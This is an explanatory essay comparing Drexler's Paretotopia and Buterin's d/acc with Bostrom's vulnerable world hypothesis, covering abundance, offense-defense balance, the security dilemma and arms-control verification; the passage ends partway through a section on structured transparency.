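# Paretotopian and defense-first alternatives to banning dangerous technology

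## What do these proposals claim, and what would they replace?

Paretotopian and defense-first proposals are plans for living with dangerous technology while banning as little of it as possible. Their supporters expect advanced artificial intelligence to make states and people much richer and protection much cheaper. They argue that most potential attackers would then gain more by cooperating than by attacking, and that governments could leave most technology legal.

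The best-known proposals come from Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote the first popular book on nanotechnology, and Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Drexler calls the futures he aims for "Paretotopia". Buterin calls his program d/acc, for decentralized defensive acceleration. Since 2025, other writers have proposed very large-scale bargaining, with AI agents negotiating for people and institutions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest statement of the position these proposals oppose in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

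### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn white balls, which are beneficial inventions, and grey ones, which do some harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Physicists could not have kept the recipe secret for long, since others would have rediscovered it, and no police force could have removed all the world's glass. Extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious about the result would have destroyed cities.

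The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop an individual or a small group from doing something that nearly everyone abhors. No mechanism reliably makes states cooperate where their vital security interests are at stake. And human motives vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

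Small groups with easily made weapons are only one way such a world could fail. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, a few powerful states hold weapons that reward whoever attacks first, so fear alone could start a war. In "worse global warming", many people each gain a little from doing something that is ruinous when they all do it. He also includes cases of bad luck, in which an experiment that everyone thought safe proves fatal. The frightened states and the polluters respond to ordinary incentives, unlike someone building a bomb at home, whose incentives are very unusual.

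Bostrom rejects stopping technological development altogether because it would require ending inventive activity almost everywhere, which he thinks would itself amount to an existential catastrophe. The two remedies he considers general enough are preventive policing, which would let each state intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction, and global governance, which would compel reluctant states to do this policing and would keep the peace among them. To show how far the policing might go, he sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software watches the feeds, and officers respond to whatever it flags. He estimates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

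He does not say that anyone should build it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody can be confident it is false. He also does not judge whether the gain in safety outweighs the danger of a tyranny that nobody could remove. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Drexler and Buterin agree that some inventions are extremely dangerous, but they dispute that surveillance and a world authority are the only adequate answer.

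### The rival claim

Their argument has three steps, which one inequality connects. A party that cares about its own gain will attack when *pG − C > B*. Here *G* is what victory would add to whatever the party will have anyway, *p* is the chance of winning, *C* is the expected loss from trying (including punishment and retaliation), and *B* is what the best available deal would add instead.

Abundance lowers *G*. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler 2018), a talk to an effective altruism conference in London, gives the example of a thousandfold growth in resources, after which even a modest share leaves every party far richer than today. Defense lowers *p*. Cheaper bargaining raises *B*. Many deals that would suit both sides now fail because it is too expensive to find the partner, check the facts and enforce the terms.

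An example with invented numbers shows why supporters treat abundance and defense as a package. Suppose *G* is 100, *p* is 0.5 and *C* is 10. The attack is then worth *pG* − *C* = 40, while the deal is worth *B* = 15. If abundance alone cuts *G* to 60, or defense alone cuts *p* to 0.3, the attack is worth 20, which is still more than the deal. If both changes happen, the attack is worth 8, which is less than the deal.

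The weak point is that this algebra describes parties who want what *G* measures, such as territory, money or safety from a rival. A member of the apocalyptic residual wants the destruction itself. More wealth does not make destruction less attractive to such a person, no deal offers a substitute for it, and the threat of punishment means little to someone who is ready to die, so *p* is the only variable left to change.

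The name Paretotopia is also somewhat misleading. An outcome is Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and no party worse off than now. Drexler uses the term for futures that more or less everyone would strongly prefer, and Paretotopia is his name for the futures of this kind that people could reach. His definition is stricter than the textbook one because trivial gains don't count, but looser because a few objectors can't veto an outcome. Tolerating a few objectors is sensible in a negotiation among states, but it doesn't help when those objectors have a pathogen.

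### Four ways to stop a home-made pathogen

A society can forbid a harmful act, make it unprofitable, make it fail, or make an alternative more attractive. All four approaches can be tested against one of Bostrom's scenarios, in which five semi-skilled people work for a year and produce a germ that could kill billions if released at a single place.

A ban has to do more than outlaw mass murder, since the five already ignore that law. Bostrom suggests licenses for amateur genetic work, background checks on staff in some laboratories, and DNA synthesis as a service from a few closely watched providers, so that nobody can buy a machine. The present barrier is low. According to Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023), a customer could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the product within five days. Controls on suppliers work as long as making the germ requires rare skills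 or equipment. After that, the state has to watch people closely enough to catch the five in the act, and a single state that declines to watch exposes all the others. The ban therefore leads to universal policing, and then to a global authority that can compel states to carry it out.

Making an attack unprofitable can deter people who want something from it. A gang that plans extortion may give up if its victims will not pay, and a government may abandon a germ that would infect its own population. Punishment deters less here than it does for most crimes because, as Buterin points out, an engineered virus may not be traceable to its maker. None of these measures would deter the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom thinks it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, which would be more than about 8,000 people today.

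Suppose better lives halved the number of people willing to cause mass destruction, from 8,000 to 4,000. Bostrom guesses that the danger from easy weapons would fall by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether a disaster would take one such person, ten, or thousands, so he treats each tenfold range as about equally likely. There are 3.9 tenfold ranges between 1 and 8,000, and halving 8,000 removes 0.3 of one, which is a little under 8 percent of the total. Prosperity and contentment may protect very well against war and still do very little to reduce this danger.

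Making the act fail means limiting the harm a germ does after it gets out. Buterin wants cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines or other protective drugs available worldwide within a month of a pandemic's start. These measures don't require anyone to know who the attackers are or what they want, and they protect equally against laboratory accidents and natural epidemics. Whether a country can afford them depends on the offense-defense balance, which is the cost of stopping an attack relative to the cost of carrying it out. A technology is defense-dominant when protection is cheaper and offense-dominant when attack is cheaper.

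The balance is harder to interpret than the definition suggests. Say the five spend $1 million and a country must spend $10 billion on air filters, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 against the defender. Because the filters keep working, the ratio falls to 100 to 1 over a hundred such attempts, and a rich country might gladly pay that since the filters would also prevent much of its influenza. The problem is reliability, because if one release can kill billions, the defense has to work nearly every time.

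An attractive alternative can keep some people from pursuing dangerous technology. Amateur biologists mostly want to tinker, and a supervised synthesis service would give them DNA without giving them the machine that makes it. Bostrom's restriction on suppliers therefore also offers an alternative. States can make a similar trade on a larger scale, each giving up its secret weapons program in return for inspections of its rivals and a share of the vaccines. People who want to kill will refuse such offers, which leaves prohibition, with all the policing it needs, or defense.

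### Where the ideas came from

Drexler had made most of these arguments more than thirty years before Bostrom's paper. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* anticipated "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He considered a verifiable worldwide ban on nanotechnology and AI and gave two reasons why it would fail. First, biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, by small and useful steps, so negotiators would find no natural place to stop. Second, dangerous replicators are microscopic and software is intangible, so inspectors could never be sure that everyone had stopped. He thought only universal policing on a totalitarian scale could maintain the ban indefinitely, and he judged that cure "roughly as dangerous as the disease".

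Instead of a ban, Drexler proposed assemblers that would make only safe products, sealed thumb-sized laboratories in which anyone could experiment, and "active shields", automated defenses that resemble an immune system. Wide access to the safe versions would weaken the motive to steal or reinvent the dangerous ones. This early plan relied on power more than later versions do. Drexler expected a "leading force", which he hoped would be the cooperating democracies, to develop the technology first, and he thought it would probably use its military superiority to stop opponents from catching up. The shields would then be needed only against whatever plotters could gather in secret. The plan also keeps a form of prohibition, because engineers would design the safe assemblers to be unable to make certain products.

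In 2002, Bostrom proposed the principle of differential technological development, which calls for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The principle can help even if every possible invention will eventually arrive, because the order of arrival still matters. By 2019, Bostrom was also noting that it only buys time where destruction keeps its advantage over defense even at technological maturity.

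The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler helped found, tried to adapt the active shield so that no single power would control it. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017) describe a network of automated monitors that would watch one another as well as everyone else, and would reveal information to humans only when an event met criteria that all parties had agreed on in advance. The network would still hold what they call "an effective monopoly of force". They also admit a problem they cannot solve, which is that once engineers have a workable design, whichever side can build it first has a reason to strike, and fear of that gives the others a reason to strike sooner.

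In his 2018 talk, Drexler turned from shields to motives, with abundance as his main argument, and he made the case again in writing in *Paretotopian goal alignment* (Drexler, 2024). In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later retrospective on his essays, he grants that abundance addresses motivation but leaves the security problem unsolved, so rivals would also need to verify one another's conduct and have defenses that work.

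Buterin comes from the technology industry, and his 2023 essay followed a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen called for faster technological progress of nearly every kind. Buterin shares much of that enthusiasm, but he takes seriously the possibility that AI could exterminate humanity, and he distrusts any plan to prevent this that gives a small group extreme power. He had polled his followers on what to do with a technology too dangerous for general release, and they overwhelmingly preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly. He names differential technology development as a root of d/acc and adds the condition that protection should depend as little as possible on a central authority. The trade outlet Bitcoinist reported that by January 2025 he was also calling for strong liability and regulatory safeguards.

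The proposals of 2025 and 2026 focus on the bargaining step. They draw on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that parties who can easily negotiate and enforce agreements will settle disputes over harm efficiently, regardless of who holds the legal rights at the start. Supporters hope that AI agents will make negotiation easy enough for this to work among millions of people at once. An efficient settlement can still be unfair, because people who start with more have more bargaining power.

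All of these writers would still forbid some things. Drexler wanted targeted delays in 1986, the Foresight authors want rules that their monitors enforce, and Buterin wants regulation as a complement to defensive technology. Their proposals still require some prohibitions where incentives and defenses are not enough. If those prohibitions are few, and states can enforce them without the surveillance and world authority that Bostrom describes, then these proposals have a good claim to replace his. Their case therefore depends on which prohibitions are needed and whether they would be effective.

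## Why would abundance stop rivals fighting over shares?

Drexler begins with two parties, A and B, dividing a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one gains the other loses. He sets the stock at 1, then lets it grow by 50 percent in one version and a thousandfold in another. Dividing the larger stock is still zero-sum, because B can't have a unit that A takes. But he argues that if the growth is large enough, A and B lose most of their reason to fight over shares.

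Suppose A and B each hold half of a stock of 1 today. If the stock grows by 50 percent, an equal split gives each of them 0.75. If A takes 90 percent instead, B is left with 0.15. B would do better if A kept all the growth, because B would still have its original 0.5. Drexler pointed out in his talk that thousandfold growth reverses B's preference. A 90 percent share for A then leaves B with 100, which is 200 times what B has now, while B would still have only 0.5 if A kept all the growth. To end up richer than today, a party needs more than a third of the stock after 50 percent growth, but just over 0.05 percent after thousandfold growth.

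Many divisions would therefore leave both sides better off than they are now, but A also needs a reason to accept 500 units when it might get 900. Drexler argues that extra resources matter less to a party that already has a lot. He assumes logarithmic utility, under which every doubling is worth the same, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. Going from 0.5 to 500 units is then worth about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), while going from 500 to 900 adds only about 0.6 (the natural logarithm of 1.8). If total resources grew by only 50 percent, an equal split would be worth about 0.4 to A and taking 90 percent would still add 0.6, so most of A's possible gain would come at B's expense.

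Trying to take nearly everything is risky because it provokes resistance that a modest claim would not. Drexler concludes that the expected gain from such an attempt is negative. Each party does best by aiming for a division that the others will regard as reasonably fair.

### When a grab pays

Drexler draws curves and gives no probabilities, but a simple gamble can be added to his model. Let *F* be the fair share that a party can have by agreement, *W* what it gets if it tries for more and wins, and *L* what it has left if it tries and fails. With logarithmic utility, the attempt pays when the chance of success is higher than

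ln(*F*/*L*) / ln(*W*/*L*).

Suppose a party's fair share of total wealth is half, seizing more would bring it 90 percent, and a failed attempt would wipe out the growth and leave it with half of today's stock. Suppose also that each doubling of its wealth is worth the same to it. If the total grows to 1.5 times today's stock, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds about 41 percent. If the total grows to 1,000 times today's stock, the chance has to exceed about 92 percent. Few governments planning a war or a coup against the international order could realistically expect to win nine times out of ten, so Drexler is right on these assumptions.

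The table gives the lowest chance of success that would justify trying for a 90 percent share. These thresholds depend on the logarithm, which values each extra unit less than the one before. If a party instead values every unit equally, the threshold at 1,000-fold growth falls to about 56 percent, and further growth hardly changes it.

| Growth of the stock | Logarithmic utility, failure cancels the growth | Linear utility, failure cancels the growth | Logarithmic utility, failure leaves 10 percent of the larger stock |
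|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 41% | 29% | 73% |
| 10 times | 80% | 53% | 73% |
| 100 times | 89% | 55% | 73% |
| 1,000 times | 92% | 56% | 73% |

There is some evidence for the logarithm. *Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism* cites the well-known finding that self-reported happiness rises with the logarithm of income, both between and within countries. But the surveys cover only incomes that exist today, and the argument works only if governments value resources the same way when the stock is a thousand times larger. Power may also have diminishing returns. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, observe that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. This is probably right, but it is less obviously true of those who have spent their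 careers trying to govern a great power.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reaches a similar threshold in a different way. In its example, the United States and China each hold 10 units. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. With logarithmic utility and even odds, the gamble is worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split offers 5,000. Each side therefore prefers the split unless it puts its own chance of winning above about 92 percent. A party with linear utility would value the same gamble at 5,000.5 units and so would narrowly prefer it to the split.

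### What a failed attempt costs

The 92 percent figure depends on what happens to a party that fails. The calculation above returns it to 0.5, as though its attempt had cancelled the growth. Suppose instead that the growth goes ahead and the loser keeps 10 percent of the enlarged stock, or 100 units. The threshold is then ln 5 / ln 9, or about 73 percent. It is the same whether the stock grows to 10 times today's size or a million times, because the formula no longer depends on the size of the stock.

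Under logarithmic utility, moving from 50 percent to 90 percent of a stock always adds ln 1.8, whether the stock is 1, 1.5 or 1,000. Abundance therefore does not change the gain from taking the larger share, measured against the fair share. In the inequality *pG − C > B*, abundance can raise *C*, the expected loss from trying to take more, but only if the attempt endangers the growth itself.

The threshold rises with the chance that a failed attempt destroys the growth. With thousandfold growth, and 10 percent left to the loser if the growth survives, the threshold is about 78 percent when that chance is one in ten and about 88 percent when it is one in two. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* states the premise more openly than the 2024 article did. It weighs the small value of a larger share against the shared interest in bringing the expansion about and not "risking its loss". It claims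 only that abundance can weaken the incentives for existential gambles, which is a narrower claim than people usually take from the thousandfold diagram.

Drexler's observation that B would still be very rich with 100 units also creates a difficulty for him, because a side that tried a grab and failed would live well too. Greater generosity toward the losing side makes starting a conflict less frightening. If victors in a rich world kept 70 percent and left the losers 30 percent, the chance of success needed to justify a grab would drop to about 60 percent, at any level of wealth.

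Economists who study war found the same cancellation. Poor people give up little by fighting, but a poor country is also a smaller prize. For this reason, the formal model in *Economic shocks and civil war* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2009) shows that the first effect, the usual explanation for civil war in poor countries, does not account for the pattern. It does explain why war follows sudden falls in income, because in a bad year people give up less by fighting while control of the country is worth about as much as ever. Theories that treat war as a failure of bargaining are no more reassuring about wealth. *Mutual Fears and Civil War* (Padró i Miquel and Chassang) notes that in those models a bigger prize gives the parties more reason to fight.

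The prospect of abundance could make fighting more attractive before the abundance arrives, unless the war would also ruin the future. A government that foresees thousandfold growth is in a similar position to a country having a very bad year. Its present income is tiny compared with what control of the future would bring, so the income it would lose during a war counts for little.

Evidence from commodity markets suggests that the form wealth takes affects conflict more than the amount. The meta-analysis *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* pooled 46 natural experiments and found that price changes have no effect on conflict on average. But higher prices for farm goods tend to reduce fighting in the regions that grow them, because they create jobs for people who might otherwise enlist, while higher oil prices can increase fighting. In Colombia, violence rose in coffee districts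 when coffee prices collapsed in the late 1990s and workers' wages fell, and it rose in the oil region when higher oil prices meant more public revenue to seize. These were civil conflicts and the price changes were modest, so they are a weak guide to rivalry between great powers. Still, data centers and automated factories would employ few people, and the wealth they produced would belong to whoever controlled the machines, which makes it look much more like oil than coffee.

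A war over Taiwan would clearly endanger growth. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) reports that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 92 percent of the world's most advanced processors, and that a single Dutch company makes the machines that print them. A nuclear war would do far more damage. Even the winner of either war might end up worse off than with an even split, since 90 percent of what remains is less than half of the original stock if the fighting destroys more than 44 percent of it. The argument is much weaker for quieter methods. Stealing a rival's AI models, buying up the energy and chip industries or racing to build more data centers need not interrupt growth, and a company or state that fails at them may still end up rich.

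### Windfalls and the single large step

Drexler himself does not think logarithmic utility describes people well. In a footnote, he imagines offering someone who receives $100,000 a year two choices, one between $100,000 and $200,000 and the other between $100 million and $200 million. Under logarithmic utility, the doubling has the same value in each case, but he says most people would be far more eager to double what they have now than to double an enormous windfall. He infers that the value people place on an outcome depends on their position when they judge it. He says it is important to his argument that decision-makers face what is in effect a single step from today's world to a vastly richer one.

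This reply is better than it may look, because the size of the stock matters again if people far below large fortunes see little difference between them. One simple formula that captures this gives a holding *x* the value *x*/(*x* + 0.5), so that the present holding is worth one half and no fortune is worth more than 1. If the loser keeps 10 percent of the larger stock, the chance of success needed to justify trying to take 90 percent is about 74 percent after growth of 50 percent, and about 90 percent after thousandfold growth. The stakes also shrink. After thousandfold growth, the difference between having 10 percent of the stock and having 90 percent is worth less than 1 percent of what the growth itself is worth. A small chance of nuclear war, or even a leader's ordinary fear of losing office, would outweigh that difference.

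How much abundance reduces fighting over shares depends on whether rulers want things they can have enough of. The formula puts a ceiling on the value of resources, so it fits a family that wants houses, travel and medicine. It fits governments badly when they compete for status, for goods that can't be divided or for causes with no upper limit, as they often do.

Treating the growth as a single step raises a separate problem. Drexler gives 3.5 percent a year as the usual pace of world growth, at which the stock grows by half in about twelve years and a thousandfold in about two hundred. No government plans two centuries ahead. It would experience the thousandfold growth as about seventeen increases of 50 percent, and would get used to each one before the next. If failure meant losing only the latest increase, the government would face the 41 percent threshold each time and would never face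 the 92 percent threshold.

Drexler's argument thus requires very fast growth. In an interview, the researcher Carl Shulman said he expects cheap artificial general intelligence (AGI) and self-replicating robots to double output every few months (Wiblin and Harris 2024, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*). At one doubling every four months, output would grow a thousandfold in a little over three years, which is well within a government's planning horizon. But governments can change their minds along the way. A state that accepted half at the start could reconsider after the fifth doubling, when it was 32 times richer and its rival had just suffered a setback. The growth would count as a single step only if the parties settled the division at the beginning and could not reopen it.

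### Whether leaders would believe in the growth

Drexler's argument depends on the prospects being "understood in advance", because rivals won't refrain from war for the sake of a future they don't expect. In 2018 he thought this condition was far from being met. He told his audience that there was no overlap between the technologies serious people found credible and those that physics and engineering showed to be realistic. He was speaking of things like superintelligent services and energy on the scale of the solar system, about 10<sup>26</sup> watts, which no foreign ministry was going to include in its plans.

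Drexler's model can show how strongly a leader must believe in growth for the argument to work. Suppose a leader gives thousandfold growth some chance of happening and otherwise expects no growth, and that a failed grab again returns the party to its present holding. If the leader puts the chance of growth at one in two, a grab is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 85 percent. At one in ten the threshold is 54 percent, and at one in a hundred it is 11 percent. This is fairly good for Drexler's argument, because a leader who thinks enormous growth is merely possible has more reason for caution than one who is certain of 50 percent growth. The argument fails with leaders who dismiss the idea, as most did in 2018.

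The best-known objection economists have put to Shulman is the Baumol effect. When some activities become very cheap, spending shifts toward those that have not, and the slow sectors hold back the whole economy. If a tenth of all work still needed people at today's speed, and the economy needed that work in fixed proportion to everything else, output could grow tenfold at most. The threshold for a grab would then be 80 percent, or 53 percent for a party with linear utility, so a grab would be somewhat more tempting than in Drexler's example.

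Drexler proposed starting with things that policymakers already found plausible. He suggested talking about very cheap solar power instead of solar-system energy, and about widespread automation instead of superintelligence, since many of the same policies follow from either. Analysts outside government could draft agreements in informal talks, which diplomats call "track two". Governments would ignore the drafts until reality gave "a hard shove". At that point a dispute over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd, and leaders whose old assumptions had collapsed would have policies ready. He also wanted everyone to expect abundance and to know that everyone else did, because a leader who expects it still has to fear a rival who doesn't.

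Expert endorsement may not be enough to bring this about. Drexler says that in 2006 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the case for manufacturing with atomic precision, found its physical principles sound and called for research. He says the political climate was hostile and people forgot the report.

Rivals who wait to be pushed into a deal may get a worse one. Forethought defines the surplus from a deal as whatever is left after each side has received just enough to prefer the deal to a contest. In its example of the United States and China, the surplus is 98 percent of all resources when the odds are even, 60 percent when one side has a nine in ten chance of winning, and 9 percent when that side has a chance of 99 in 100. In the last case a deal is still possible, but the favorite would insist on at least 91 percent. News about the race could shift the odds either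 way, and a shift away from even odds removes more surplus than an equal shift toward them adds, so both sides should expect the surplus to shrink as they wait.

The evidence that would make abundance believable, such as one country's factories doubling their output every few months, would also reveal who was ahead. By the time leaders were convinced of the growth, the one in front might no longer accept an equal split. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, however, holds that algorithmic progress, secret programs and the outcome of any clash between AI systems will stay uncertain until it is too late to change course, so nobody can be justifiably confident of winning. If he is right, there will still be time for a deal after the growth has begun. But leaders often feel confident without justification, and the share they demand depends on how confident they feel.

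### Whether the gains would reach them

Drexler's model assumes that two parties share the growth equally, so each ends up with 500 units. Real growth will belong to someone in particular. A party that expects none of it has nothing to lose by disrupting it, and even a party that expects a large gain may still have reason to fight. If a country expects 1 percent of the thousandfold stock, it will have 10 units, or 20 times what it holds today. A grab for 90 percent is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 40 percent, almost the same threshold as for an equal split after growth of 50 percent. Weak countries seldom have close to a 40 percent chance of seizing the world's wealth, so the result matters more for a country that is falling behind in the race for AI but still has a powerful army.

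Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes a worst case, not a prediction, in which the gains fail to spread. In his scenario, governments desperate for growth and afraid of their rivals exempt AI companies from land, energy and data rules. With state backing and cheap capital, these companies buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and logistics firms, until a few conglomerates in the United States and China make up much of the world economy. Firms elsewhere reorganize around the conglomerates' models, then lose their profits to rising prices. Other governments lose income tax as their citizens lose work, and they cannot make it up from foreign companies that book their profits in tax havens.

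Carvalho also argues that owners of capital have shared their wealth in the past partly because they needed workers and soldiers and feared unrest. Robots and automated surveillance would remove both reasons. *Intelligence Curse* likewise argues that once AI does the work, powerful states and companies no longer have an incentive to care about ordinary people. In Carvalho's scenario, there might be no economic take-off to share, because rich families could use their own robots to make what they want and stop trading with everyone else, shrinking measured output.

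However, even a little generosity would do a lot of good in a very rich world. Bostrom and his co-authors calculate that if world output rose 50 to 75 times, 5 percent of it would pay every person alive $40,000 a year. They conclude that with so much wealth, it hardly matters whether a very rich state gives away 0.1 percent of its income or 10 percent, as long as it gives something. In Carvalho's scenario, the rich give nothing. Which of these outcomes occurs depends on politics, which Drexler's model does not address. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an essay warmly sympathetic to him, lists economic concentration among the questions he says little about.

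Distributing claims in advance is one possible remedy, though the record is mixed. According to Forethought, Russia gave its citizens equal vouchers for state property in the 1990s. Most people were struggling with high inflation and had no experience of shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders ended up with the assets. Carvalho prefers to limit the power of AI companies through competition policy and to have other advanced countries build their own AI systems. He also thinks the danger is smaller if AI turns out to be cheap, which he came to see as much more likely after the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched leading American systems at lower cost. Cheap AI would let every country have its own systems and remove the threat of being cut off, although companies that control the applications might still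 grow very powerful.

Fear of a rival's permanent dominance could also keep a country from accepting the half that the model promises it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* raises the concern that whoever first reaches the unclaimed energy and materials of the solar system, where the available sunlight is about a billion times what reaches the Earth, could outgrow everyone else and turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority. A country that feared this would expect to lose everything if it held back and its rival did not, rather than to keep a fair share. It would therefore race even if it wanted only its half. Drexler's article asserts that a party with 100 units can be secure beside one with 900, but it defers the explanation.

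## How could defense make cooperation safe between rivals?

Abundance gives rivals a reason to share, but it does not protect a country that shares from one that doesn't. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler treats a neighbor's wealth as dangerous only when it is used to attack. He therefore aims for "defensive stability", where each side can protect itself without threatening the others and no one gains by striking first. He thinks advanced AI could help achieve this by designing and building defenses on an enormous scale, and by letting rivals check one another's arsenals without learning one another's secrets.

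### The security dilemma

States that want nothing from one another can still end up in an arms race. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis traced this to the fact that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A household can put bars on its windows without threatening its neighbors, but the large navy Britain needed before the First World War to keep its shipping lanes open could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a fleet too, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers this half correct, because Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British often overlooked how exposed the Germans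 already felt.

Jervis thinks the main driver of the security dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it trusted a rival who then cheated. A state that could survive the betrayal can wait and see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was fairly relaxed about unrest on the Continent because it was an island. Austria, which had strong powers all around it, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' internal affairs.

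The severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether a state can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. Jervis combined these two factors into four cases.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Most dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and gain by striking first. Europe before 1914 came close to this. | Arming still alarms others, but it adds more to one side's safety than it takes from the other's. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
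| **Offensive and defensive weapons look different** | Attack may pay, but an aggressor's purchases give warning of its plans. | Safest. States can protect themselves without alarming anyone, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

Drexler's resource model left open how a party with 100 units of resources could be secure beside one with 900. A large advantage for defense would make this possible. Suppose the richer party spends a tenth of its wealth, or 90 units, on offensive forces. If one unit of defense cancels one unit of attack, the poorer party must spend 90 of its 100 units to be safe. If one unit of defense cancels ten, the poorer party needs to spend only 9.

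Cheap defenses don't make cooperation safe if the side that shoots first can destroy them. Jervis also asks whether, given the forces both sides already have, a state does better by attacking or by waiting. If attacking is better, any crisis could start a war that neither side wanted.

Leaders also have to know that defense has the advantage. Jervis thinks Europe in the decade after 1900 would have been an example of the safest of his four cases if leaders had understood their own technology. Germany could have secured itself with strong defenses, and France could have made its frontier almost impregnable. But Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded most leaders that attack had a big advantage, and they planned accordingly.

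Nuclear weapons make it harder to say what counts as defensive. Jervis regarded submarine-based missiles as defensive because they suited retaliation and were of little use for finding and sinking the other side's submarines. Each side could build more of them without endangering the other's. But when peace rests on each side's ability to destroy the other in reply, a shield over one country's cities is threatening because it could let that country attack without fear of retaliation. Jervis notes that this was one reason for the agreements limiting missile defenses. Drexler's defensive systems would cause the same alarm if one side completed them first, so rivals would have to build them at about the same pace and be able to observe each other's progress.

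Some rivalries have causes other than the security dilemma. The historian Francis Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recalls being stunned to realize that Jervis did not think it had caused the Cold War. If two states want incompatible things, reassurance removes only part of their reason to arm.

### Drexler's payoff matrix

In his 2025 essay *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler reduces a great power's choice to four outcomes. The state can cooperate by working toward defensive stability, or it can try to dominate its rival. The table shows that state's payoff for each outcome.

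| | Rival cooperates | Rival tries to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| **State cooperates** | +95 | −100 |
| **State tries to dominate** | +100 | ±100, or about 0 on average at even odds |

Drexler thinks that informed, rational states with confidence in one another would choose to cooperate. In his view, states don't cooperate now because hardly anyone believes that defensive stability is possible, so racing looks like the only realistic option. Jervis gives an old example of overlooking the option to cooperate. A 1903 British army memorandum considered what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

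However, each side has a reason to cheat under Drexler's own numbers. A state that is certain of its rival's cooperation gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by dominating. If the rival is racing, the state gets −100 by cooperating and about 0 by racing too. Trying to dominate scores higher in both cases, so mutual confidence is not enough. The advantage of cheating on a cooperating rival is only 5 points because Drexler assumes that an already very rich state gains little by taking everything. He admits in a footnote that this assumption may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred national soil.

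The case for cooperating therefore depends on verification. Suppose a state that secretly prepares to dominate gets 100 if nobody notices, while discovery returns both sides to a race worth 0 on average. If the chance of discovery is *q*, cheating is worth 100(1 − *q*), which is less than the 95 from cooperating once *q* exceeds 5 percent, a level even poor inspectors could achieve. If leaders value victory at 200, the chance of discovery must exceed about 53 percent to deter cheating. The threshold rises to 70 percent if they also value victory at 200 in an open race, because an even race is then worth 50 to them and they lose less if they are discovered.

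A head start makes cheating harder to deter. Suppose a cheating state has a 70 percent chance of winning the race by the time it is discovered. If victory is worth 100, the race is worth 40 to that state, and a chance of discovery of just over 8 percent is still enough to deter cheating. If victory is worth 200, the race is worth 110, which is more than cooperation is worth, so the state would cheat even if discovery were certain. To deter cheating, inspectors therefore have to find violations early as well as often.

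Strong defenses reduce the burden on inspectors, because an attack that they miss can still fail. In the harder case, where victory is worth 200, if failure and discovery both lead back to a race worth 0, cheating is unattractive when it succeeds less than 47.5 percent of the time. Inspectors who catch 30 percent of cheats would not be enough alone, nor would defenses that stop 35 percent of attacks. Together they let about 46 percent of attempts succeed, which is just below that threshold.

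### Revealing one fact and hiding the rest

Arms inspection has usually meant letting foreigners look around. *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) proposes a narrower approach called structured transparency, which reveals one agreed piece of information, such as whether a state is keeping a treaty, and keeps the rest secret. It combines several tools. To see what each one does, suppose two states promise not to train military AI systems above a certain size and let each other check their data centers.

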